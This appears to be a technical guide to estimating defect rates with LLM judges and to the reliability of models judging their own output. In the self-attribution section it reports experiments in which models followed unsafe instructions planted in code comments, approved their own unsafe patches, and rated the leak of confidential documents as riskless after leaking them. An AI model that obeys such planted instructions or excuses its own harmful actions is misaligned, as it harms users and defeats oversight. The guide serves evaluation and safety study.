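The 12 faults in the bottom group are the hardest to find because they are spread among 6,480 live replies. A random sample of 200 of those replies would contain fewer than one fault on average. Estimating the number of these faults takes less work with faulty probes. The judge gave its lowest score to 3 of the 50 faulty probes, so it probably gives that score to between 2% and 16% of faults, or 4 to 32 of the 200 live ones.

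## Estimating the true defect rate from flags

Besides finding individual faults, the shop may want to know what share of all its replies are wrong, for example to decide whether a new version of the assistant is good enough to keep. The share the judge flags can be far from the true share, even though the judge has read every reply.

Suppose the assistant has got worse, and 500 of this month's 10,000 replies (5%) are faulty. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so its verdicts look like this:

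| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 13.5% of the replies, nearly three times the true fault rate. Only about 30% of its flags are right, and it misses 100 faults. The flag rate is too high because the judge wrongly flags 10% of the sound replies, and there are so many sound replies that these false alarms outnumber the faults. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows when the error changes direction. This judge's flag rate is too high when less than a third of the replies are faulty and too low when more than a third are.

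### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true fault rate, p the flag rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come either from faulty replies that the judge catches or from sound replies that it wrongly flags, so

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

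For the shop, the estimate is (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 5%, which is correct. The calculation subtracts the 10% of replies that the judge would flag even if none were faulty, then divides by Youden's J, which is 0.70 here. It doesn't identify which replies are faulty.

A small error in the measured specificity can greatly change the corrected estimate. Suppose the true defect rate is 5% and the judge's specificity on live replies is 0.93, but the shop's probes gave 0.90. The judge then flags 10.65% of the replies, and the shop calculates (0.1065 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 0.9%. The estimate leaves out about four fifths of the faults because the judge is slightly better than the shop believes. If the real specificity is 0.87, the estimate is 9.1%, and if it is 0.95, the estimate is negative.

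A formula from Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why. Converted to count faults as positive, it gives the error in the estimate as

[θ × (error in Se) − (1 − θ) × (error in Sp)] / J

where each "error" is the real value minus the one the shop used, and J is calculated from the values the shop used. With 5% faults, a mistake in the specificity counts 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. If the real sensitivity were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the estimate would only fall from 5% to 4.3%. Sound probes that are a little easier or harder than live replies can therefore ruin the estimate.

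### Including the uncertainty of the probes

Even if the probes resemble live replies perfectly, there are only so many of them. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that includes this uncertainty. With n live replies, m₀ sound probes and m₁ faulty probes, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Suppose the shop has 100 probes of each kind. If it treated the judge's error rates as exact and counted only the sampling error in live replies, its 95% interval would run from 4% to 6%. The full formula gives 5% plus or minus 8 points, so the interval runs from zero to 13%. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which lowers the upper end to 12%. In their simulations, with a judge of 0.70 sensitivity and 0.90 specificity, intervals around the raw flag rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected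 intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The sound probes account for 98% of the variance in the shop's case. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of probes, which would make about 164 of the 200 probes sound ones and shrink the margin from 8 points to 6.4. The best mix depends on what the shop wants to learn, because it would need many more faulty probes to show that the judge rarely misses a defect.

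Staff could instead read 200 random live replies and count the faults. At a true rate of 5%, the margin of error would be 3 points, much smaller than the corrected estimate's margin with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to improve on human labels alone. At a 5% fault rate, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 96% on both. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

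The shop can reuse probes next month, while a random sample only describes the month it came from.

### Prediction-powered inference

The shop can also use prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines the judge's verdicts with human checks of a random sample of live replies. The shop takes the judge's flag rate in that sample and subtracts the defect rate people found there. It then subtracts this difference from the judge's flag rate on the remaining replies.

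Suppose staff check 400 replies without regard to the judge's verdicts. They find 20 faults, and the judge had flagged 54 replies. The judge's rate was too high by 34 in 400, or 8.5 points. Subtracting this from the judge's 13.5% flag rate gives an estimated defect rate of 5%. The shop doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity, and because the checked replies are live ones, it doesn't have to worry about whether its probes are realistic.

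With a judge this noisy, however, plain PPI is less precise than the 20 faults in 400 on their own. A refined version called PPI++ starts with the human count and lets the judge adjust it only as much as the judge's accuracy justifies:

estimate = fault rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate elsewhere − flag rate in the sample)

The shop chooses λ to minimise the variance, which gives about 0.27 here. Suppose the sample contains 23 faults and 60 flags. The flag rate is 15% in the sample and 13.4% elsewhere, which suggests that the sample has more faults than usual. PPI++ therefore lowers the estimate from 5.75% to about 5.3%. If the judge were useless, λ would be near zero and the shop would keep the human count.

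Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give these margins for the shop if it bases every method on the same 400 checked replies:

| Method | 95% margin around 5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.4 points |
| Plain PPI | ±3.1 points |
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 points |
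| PPI++ | ±1.9 points |

PPI's weakness is that it needs fresh labels whenever the fault rate changes. Suppose the fault rate rises to 10% next month, but the shop keeps using this month's 400 labels. The judge now flags 17% of the replies. PPI subtracts the old difference of 8.5 points and gives 8.5%, while PPI++ gives about 6% because it relies heavily on the old human count. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70, or exactly 10%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But it is right only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, and a new version of the assistant may make faults that are harder to spot. A few hundred fresh labels a month seem safer for a shop that can afford them.

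Counting very rare faults takes many labels with any of these methods. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* points out that the number of labels needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

That 2026 paper also notes that 2,000 test outputs per model typically contain no failures, so they give only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate a 5% rate to within a fifth of its value, the shop would need to label about 1,800 randomly chosen outputs. A 0.5% rate would require about 19,000.

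### Why people must also read unflagged replies

If staff read only the 1,350 flagged replies, they will find 400 faulty ones. As in error seeding, they can't tell from that number how many remain. They may conclude that 4% of replies are wrong, but they would also find 400 if 1,000 replies were faulty and the judge caught only 40% of them.

A team that already reviews every flag can fix this by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged replies. Suppose staff read 600 of the 8,650 unflagged replies and find seven faults. At that rate, all 8,650 would contain about 100 faults, with an interval from roughly 50 to 210. Adding the 400 faults already found among the flagged replies gives an overall defect rate between 4.5% and 6.1%.

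The shop must scale up the two groups separately, because staff have read all of the flagged replies but only 7% of the unflagged ones. The fault rate among all the replies they read would be about 21%, but flagged replies are overrepresented in that figure. The PPI formulas above also require treating the groups separately, because they assume that the choice of replies to check doesn't depend on the judge's verdict.

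### Comparing two generators with one set of error rates

When the shop compares two assistants, it can use fewer labels by measuring the judge's error rates on one assistant's replies and applying them to both. Dividing the difference in flag rates by J then gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference in defect rates. Fiedler, of the job-search company Indeed, examined what happens when the judge's error rates differ between the two models being compared.

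He recommends checking J to see whether the judge is accurate enough for the correction to be stable, and ΔJ, the difference between the judge's J on the two generators, to see whether using the same error rates for both is plausible. If the interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the shop should not use the same rates.

In his main test, two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and had no answer key. In biology, Gemma 3 was wrong on 23.4% of the questions and Qwen on 28.2%, a difference of 4.8 points.

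Mistral Large wrongly flagged 25% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Its J was 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen. Some of those false alarms may have been fair criticism, since the judge assessed the reasoning and a model can reach the right letter by poor reasoning. Whatever the cause, applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma 3's flag rate of 30.1% gives

(0.301 + 0.988 − 1) / (0.395 + 0.988 − 1) = 75%

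which is more than three times Gemma 3's real fault rate. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A negative number means that Gemma 3 appears worse.

| Estimate | Biology, judged by Mistral Large | Biology, judged by Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics, judged by Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw flags | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
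| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw flags already favoured the wrong model. The shared correction made the error much larger, and its interval still excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and got the direction right, but overestimated the difference.

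The auditor would have had a warning from ΔJ about biology, where its interval was far from zero with both judges. The interval for mathematics included zero, so there was no clear warning there, even though the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen in what was nearly a tie.

ΔJ can also miss a problem when sensitivity and specificity differ in opposite directions. On engineering questions, Mistral Large caught 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma 3's, and was slightly less likely to flag Gemma 3's correct answers. These differences partly cancelled in ΔJ, whose interval included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points, but its real lead was 1.2 points. An auditor should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately for each generator, and specificity matters most at the shop's 5% fault rate.

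### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the generator, any such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many outputs the judge evaluates.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, each human label can do the work of at most

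1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues showed that no unbiased method can beat this, and that PPI++ reaches it. They then showed that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the generator is right. The factor is then at most 2.

The shop's assistant is right 95% of the time and its judge 89.5% of the time, so the limit applies. Here ρ² is only 0.20, which gives a factor of 1.25. With the judge, 400 human labels estimate the defect rate about as precisely as 500 without it. A judge that caught all 500 faults and raised 500 false alarms would also be right 95% of the time, and the factor would be 1.9.

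Dorner and colleagues found similar limits in practice on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and on Zheng and colleagues' chatbot comparisons. The factor exceeded 2 only when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. A judge that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts did somewhat better, but the factor still stayed below 2 when the generator was about as strong as the judge or stronger.

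The proof assumes that people label a uniform random sample, that each output is simply right or wrong, and that the estimate is unbiased. Relaxing these assumptions has brought modest gains so far. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trades a little bias for less variance. The method fits the fault rate, sensitivity and specificity together, but keeps the judge's error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 labelled faults, the fitted sensitivity must lie between about 67% and 87%. This reduced the mean squared error by up to roughly 9%. Fitting separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to roughly 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

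The assumption about accuracy leaves more room to raise the limit, because it concerns only the judge's accuracy on this task, regardless of its size or general ability. An assistant may have to find the right rule in a long conversation, while its judge only has to compare one sentence with the relevant paragraph of the policy. If that makes judging much easier, a small judge can be right more often than a frontier generator. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises from 2 to 10 when the judge makes a fifth as many errors as the generator.

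Suppose a judge with the right paragraph catches 450 of the 500 faults and raises only 50 false alarms. It is wrong on 1% of replies and the assistant on 5%, so the factor is 5, and 80 human labels are as useful as 400 would be without the judge. But this requires a specificity of about 99.5%, and giving a judge the source doesn't guarantee anything close to that. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, judges with the source document had a balanced accuracy of just under 0.8. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would be wrong on 20% of the shop's replies.

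The judge remains just as useful for finding individual faults. Staff who follow the original judge's flags find 400 faults by reading 1,350 replies. They would need to read about 8,000 randomly chosen replies to find as many.

### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

The methods so far treat the judge's error rates as a few fixed numbers. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find out what those errors depend on while also comparing the generators. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and uses the term "autograders" for judges.

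Their framework uses generalised linear models, which explain each score as a sum of separate effects. For yes-or-no flags, a simple version would be

log-odds of a flag = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the generator + effect of the pairing

Graders include people and judges. In the shop's example, people would flag 5% of the replies and the judge 13.5%. The judge's odds of flagging are therefore about three times as high, a difference of 1.09 in log-odds. The pairing effect shows whether a judge is unusually strict or lenient towards one generator, including one from its own family. Auditors can add effects for individual questions or for reply length, and can compare a group of judges with a group of people.

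The models are Bayesian, so they return a range of plausible values for each effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that this helps when labels are few or noisy. The models can also help explain poor agreement between graders. In one example, human and automated graders disagreed badly, but agreement rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's general tendency to score high or low, because the graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better.

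All the examples use simulated data, so they show how to do the analysis but provide no evidence about how real judges behave. The grader effect alone is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a judge that flagged 13.5% of replies at random would have the same effect as the shop's judge. To learn whether a judge is unfair to one of two generators, the shop still needs human labels on replies from both, which sharing error rates was supposed to make unnecessary.

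## How reliably a model judges its own output

The cheapest way to check the shop's replies would be to use the assistant that wrote them. It has already processed the customer's message and the policy, so the provider can reuse much of that computation, and the shop doesn't need a second model. But self-judging can fail for three reasons, and they don't all have the same remedy.

Suppose the assistant has just promised the customer with the boots 60 days. If the shop asks "Is that right?" in the same conversation, the promise is in the assistant's own turn, and models tend to rate text there leniently. If the shop pastes the reply into a new conversation, the wording is still typical of the model, and models tend to prefer familiar wording. And if the assistant promised 60 days because it misunderstands the policy, it will probably misunderstand it again when it checks.

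| Cause of failure | Does a fresh conversation remove it? | Does a different model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reply stands in the model's own turn | Yes | Yes |
| The wording is familiar to the model | No | Partly, if the other model would have worded it differently |
| The model lacks the knowledge to see the fault | No | Only if the other model has that knowledge |

Supplying the policy can fill a gap in knowledge whichever model does the judging, but it doesn't help a model that misreads the policy.

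### Rating an output in the same conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured the effect of the assistant's turn by keeping each output the same and changing where it appeared. The researchers, from Anthropic and the research programme MATS, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They compared three arrangements:

- Same turn: the model writes the output and rates it in a single reply.
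- Later turn: the model writes the output, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Fresh context: the user pastes the output into a new conversation and asks for a rating.

In the test of code correctness, models wrote patches for real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. The AUROC of the ratings was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Given one failing and one working patch, the model would rank them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% of the time in the same turn. The leniency raised ratings of failing patches, which an auditor wants to catch, more than ratings of working ones.

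These figures seem to describe one judge, not an average over the ten models. The paper's text and a figure caption differ on whether that judge was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a judge that only reads code, so the failing patches may have been unusually easy to recognise.

Khullar and colleagues also hid unsafe instructions in code comments that seemed to come from the maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed those instructions, for example by leaving the program's database open to attack, and asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. In a simulated company mailbox, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had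 just leaked them itself. The opposite shift, from a low rating to a high one, was 5 to 10 times rarer.

The bias appeared in every model, though not in every combination of model and task. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated the code didn't reliably reduce the bias.

Telling the model who wrote the output had little effect on its ratings in a fresh context. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The shop could therefore write "you wrote this reply" at the top of the prompt without much harm, as long as it started a new conversation.

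### Why tests on fixed examples overrate self-checking

A convenient way to test a self-judge is to take a fixed set of outputs it didn't write and insert each one into the conversation as if it had. When Khullar and colleagues did this with patches from another model, the AUROC was 0.99 whether the judging took place in the same turn or a later one. A team that ran only this test would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh conversation. It would then deploy a judge whose real AUROC was 0.89 or 0.92, with a threshold chosen for a better judge.

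When the models rated their own and one another's patches, they were lenient mainly toward their own. They apparently respond to something in their own writing as well as to its position.

The shop's planted faults have the same weakness. If staff change "30" to "60" in one of the assistant's replies, the assistant may detect that error more easily than one it made itself. To measure self-judging, the shop needs to use faults the assistant made itself and ask for each rating in the conversation that produced the reply.

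Text inserted into a model's own turn can also shift its ratings. Fixed actions in 200 computer-use scenarios, many of them about phishing emails, got noticeably different ratings when they appeared in the model's turn. In a test with essays the models hadn't written, the shift often went the other way, and seven of the ten models rated the essays as more harmful, on average, when they appeared to be the model's own. Claude 3.5 Haiku became 0.74 points more lenient, while Gemma 3 27B became 2.42 points stricter.

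All of these tests used short, simple prompts. An agent that has worked on a task for hours might judge its earlier steps more leniently, or almost as if they were somebody else's work, but there is little evidence for either.

### Noticing an error without a prompt to look

A request for a rating at least tells the model to look for faults. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct errors without being asked. It placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, the error was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model corrected this error in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it.

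The "blind spot" in this test is

1 − (right answers after an error in the model's turn) / (right answers after the same error in the user's turn)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% after its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.

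The models were able to correct these errors, since they did so when the errors appeared in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Tsui attributes the problem to ordinary instruction datasets, which contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. The median example in these datasets has no words such as "wait" or "hold on", compared with medians of 30 and 170 in two datasets of reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

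Models with reasoning training had a small blind spot or none. That is good news for current assistants, since most have such training. The result is compatible with the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in reasoning models. They asked for a rating, which probably has some of the same effect as "Wait", and models were still biased when they rated their own patches.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about older kinds of model. They planted errors in the step-by-step reasoning of a range of open models and found that the models often corrected them within the same reply, even without training in long reasoning. The findings may differ because a model in the middle of its reasoning still has steps left in which the mistake can surface, while a model that has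 finished its answer can stop there.

### Measuring self-preference

The reply keeps the same wording when it is moved to a fresh conversation. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models "self-preference", and most measure it by asking the judge to pick the better of two answers.

An early study, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), compared the judgments of eight models, all now obsolete, with human votes on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. Several weaker models had a difference near zero or slightly below it.

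"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" suggests that judges favour familiar text, whether or not they wrote it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model. Most of the open models tested favoured low-perplexity answers, generally more strongly than people did, and did so about equally for their own answers and for other models'. GPT-4 had the largest bias, but its perplexities weren't available, so the explanation wasn't tested on it.

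The 0.52 figure may also overstate that bias. People preferred the other model's answer in only 278 of the 2,238 comparisons, or 12%. Because GPT-4's answer was usually better, some of those 278 votes were probably mistakes or matters of taste. Even a fair judge would disagree with those votes and so appear biased.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to separate bias from quality. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answers, minus the share in which those answers deserve to win. Three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, decide what the answers deserve. In these four examples, the other answers came from Llama 3.1 70B:

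| Judge | Wins it gave itself | Wins it deserved | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |

Without the correction, QwQ would look extremely biased only because its answers were much better than Llama's. The last two judges are reasoning models, so reasoning training doesn't guarantee a lower score.

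The correction depends on how accurately the three models judge. On 100 comparisons that people also judged, the models gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 66%, and people gave it 63%. The models and people agreed on 74 of the 100 items. The three-point error in the win rate is larger than most of the scores in the table, so those scores are weak evidence of bias.

The same study found much higher DBG scores for small models. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored +41.7, while the version with 14 billion scored +2.1. Some of that difference may come from poor judging. A judge that picked at random would give itself 50% of the wins, and if its answers should have won only 10%, it would score +40 without any preference for its own work.

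There is better evidence that wording matters. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style, the base Llama 3.1 8B model's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2, although the content stayed nearly the same. The shop could rewrite replies before judging them, but the rewriting model might change "30 days".

Models differ greatly in how they rate themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models judge answers to the prompts of Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. They computed a rating for each model from each judge's verdicts. GPT-4o's rating of itself was 38% below the average from the other judges, while GLM-4-Flash's was 90% above it. On another dataset, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%. These figures measure disagreement with other judges, which may be wrong, but such wide variation makes it hard to apply one standard correction for self-preference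 to every model.

UDA trains a small network to pull the judges' ratings towards their consensus, without human labels. On the second dataset this narrowed the range to between −15% and +4%, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The method can make an already accurate judge worse, and a bias that most judges share stays in the consensus.

Developers' reports about themselves can also depend on models judging their own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, and noted that its own models made the ratings. This may have biased the estimate, though not necessarily upward, since some models underrate themselves. Ratings of the same work by people or another company's model would help show whether the estimate is biased and in which direction.

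### Deserved and harmful self-preference

A good model's preference for its own answer is often justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers could be checked with an answer key or a program. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task.

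On mathematics pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time, compared with 73% on factual questions.

The 97% and the 86% are compatible because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose it compares 1,000 such pairs. Its own answer is right in 960, and it chooses that answer every time. Its own answer is wrong in the other 40, but it still chooses it in 34 of them. It therefore chooses its own answer 994 times and is right in 960 of those, or 97%. Someone comparing the two models overall could accept 34 mistakes in 1,000, but an auditor looking for the 40 wrong answers would find only six.

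Stronger models tended to have a higher rate of harmful preference for their own outputs, although they made fewer errors. Having the judge write a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced this preference.

Harmful preference in this sense can come from a mistake about the answer rather than from favouritism. If a model judges the answer to be 12 when it is 15, it will prefer 12 no matter who wrote it. The experiment can't separate this from a preference for the model's own style. The distinction matters because rewriting the answer in another style might remove a style preference but wouldn't correct the mistake.

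Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the models of the time struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B spoiled many correct solutions when told to revise them, which suggests that small recent models still have the problem.

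When Tsui presented models with their own natural errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This suggests that moving a reply into a user's turn helps models catch only a minority of their natural errors. The models may still have known enough to catch the rest and failed to use that knowledge. Inserted errors had been much easier to correct, partly because many of them were mistakes that the models would rarely have made.

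This seems hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured when a model rated its own patches in a fresh context, but the tasks and the standards of success were different. Tsui's benchmark requires a model to reach the right answer, while a high AUROC only requires it to rate bad patches lower than good ones. A model may well detect an error that it can't fix, and detection would be enough for an audit.

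### Training a model to predict its own marks

Training might make models better at judging their own output. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) taught small models to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give their answers. After each answer, the model writes its predicted scores, from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

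The training alternates between two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers and for accurate predictions. In the second, the researchers replace the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's actual scores and train the model only on those scores, so this phase doesn't directly change how the model answers. They chose examples from across the range of scores because most answers score near the middle, and a model could otherwise learn to predict a middle score every time. Fifteen rounds used 160 different examples in total.

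Calibration here means agreement, measured as (1 − average error / 9)². On the validation split of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 0.63 before this training and 0.73 after it, which means its typical error fell from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. Llama-3-8B-Base improved from 0.50 to 0.75. The improvement also held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the marking, so the models hadn't merely learned to match GPT-5.4's marking.

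A model that always guessed the same score could do better than the untrained model's 0.63. If GPT-5.4's scores were on average 1.5 points away from that guess, the model would get (1 − 1.5/9)² = 0.69. After training, however, the predictions were accurate for low, middling and high scores, which a fixed guess could not achieve.

The study tested two small base models with one training run per condition, and no person checked the scores. Its results show that a model can learn to predict another model's scores, but not how many faults the trained model would catch. If GPT-5.4 overlooks a fault, the trained model has learned to overlook it too. Customers of a commercial model generally can't train it this way.

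Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, asked eleven models with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters to predict, before answering, whether Llama 3.3 70B would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Larger models, especially reasoning models, often predicted their grades fairly well, but the small ones typically did no better than guessing.

The small models improved a lot when the prompt included a "report card" listing the grade they most often got on each of the five datasets. The average improvement across datasets reached 55% for some models, and fine-tuning brought similar gains. The card mainly helps a model identify the kind of question. If the shop's assistant usually does badly on questions about Christmas returns, it could use the card to pass them all to a stronger model, but the card wouldn't help it identify which of its answers to them are wrong.

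### Same model, same family or another family

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of self-judging with external judging, covering 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In its main comparison, 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families judged answers to nine kinds of task, including mathematics, Sudoku and science questions. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The judge always received the problem and an answer to assess, so the conditions differed in which model wrote the answer, not in where the answer appeared in a conversation.

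Lu and colleagues measured the benefit as "verifier gain":

gain = share of passed answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The share of sound answers among those the judge passes, minus the share among all answers, predicts how much a system would improve if the generator kept trying until the judge passed an answer. In the month when 500 of the shop's 10,000 replies were faulty, the judge passed 8,650 replies, of which 8,550 were sound. Sound replies made up 98.8% of those passed and 95% of all replies, a gain of 3.8 points. If the judge had missed 300 faults instead of 100, the gain would have been only 1.6 points.

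Gains were smallest when models judged their own outputs, slightly larger when they judged outputs from their own family, and largest when they judged outputs from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Across pairs of different models, a judge accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled the judge's own. This supports choosing a judge that reasons differently from the generator, rather than just any other model.

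For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the most recent families in the study, self-judging added almost nothing. One reason may be that these models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a reasoning model has already checked its work, the mistakes left for a second check are mostly ones it couldn't find the first time.

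Judges also brought larger gains on logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. By contrast, anyone can check a finished Sudoku by going through its rows, columns and boxes.

The averages probably exaggerate the advantage of using a judge from another family. A strong model that judges other families is often checking weaker generators, which leave more room for improvement. The shop's judge has a gain of 3.8 points with an assistant that is right 95% of the time, but would have a gain of about 32 points with one that is right half the time. Weaker generators probably also make more obvious mistakes. A fairer test would compare judges of similar ability on the same generator's answers.

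### From a self-check to an outside judge

The shop can move away from self-checking in steps:

| Arrangement | Evidence for it over the row above | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rates its reply in the same turn | None; this is the starting point | |
| The shop asks for a rating in a later turn | AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.92 on code in Khullar and colleagues' test | A small difference on one task, and approvals of unsafe patches rose most in later turns |
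| The same model rates the reply in a fresh conversation | AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.99 in the same test | Long agent sessions; Tsui's models still missed most of their natural errors when these came from a user |
| Another model from the same family | Slightly larger gains on average in Lu and colleagues' study | Strong judges tended to pass their family's wrong answers; the generators also differed in ability |
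| A model from another family | The largest gains in that study, and fewer missed errors when solutions were less alike | Comparisons on the same generator; current frontier models |

The third row offers the most benefit for the least effort. A fresh conversation uses only the tokens needed to reread the reply and the policy, and the shop doesn't need a contract with another provider. The evidence for the last two rows comes mostly from open models from 2024 and 2025. Apollo Research's finding that Claude models share scoring errors, as do GPT models, is a further reason to use a judge from another model family, although it concerns severity scores and not missed faults.

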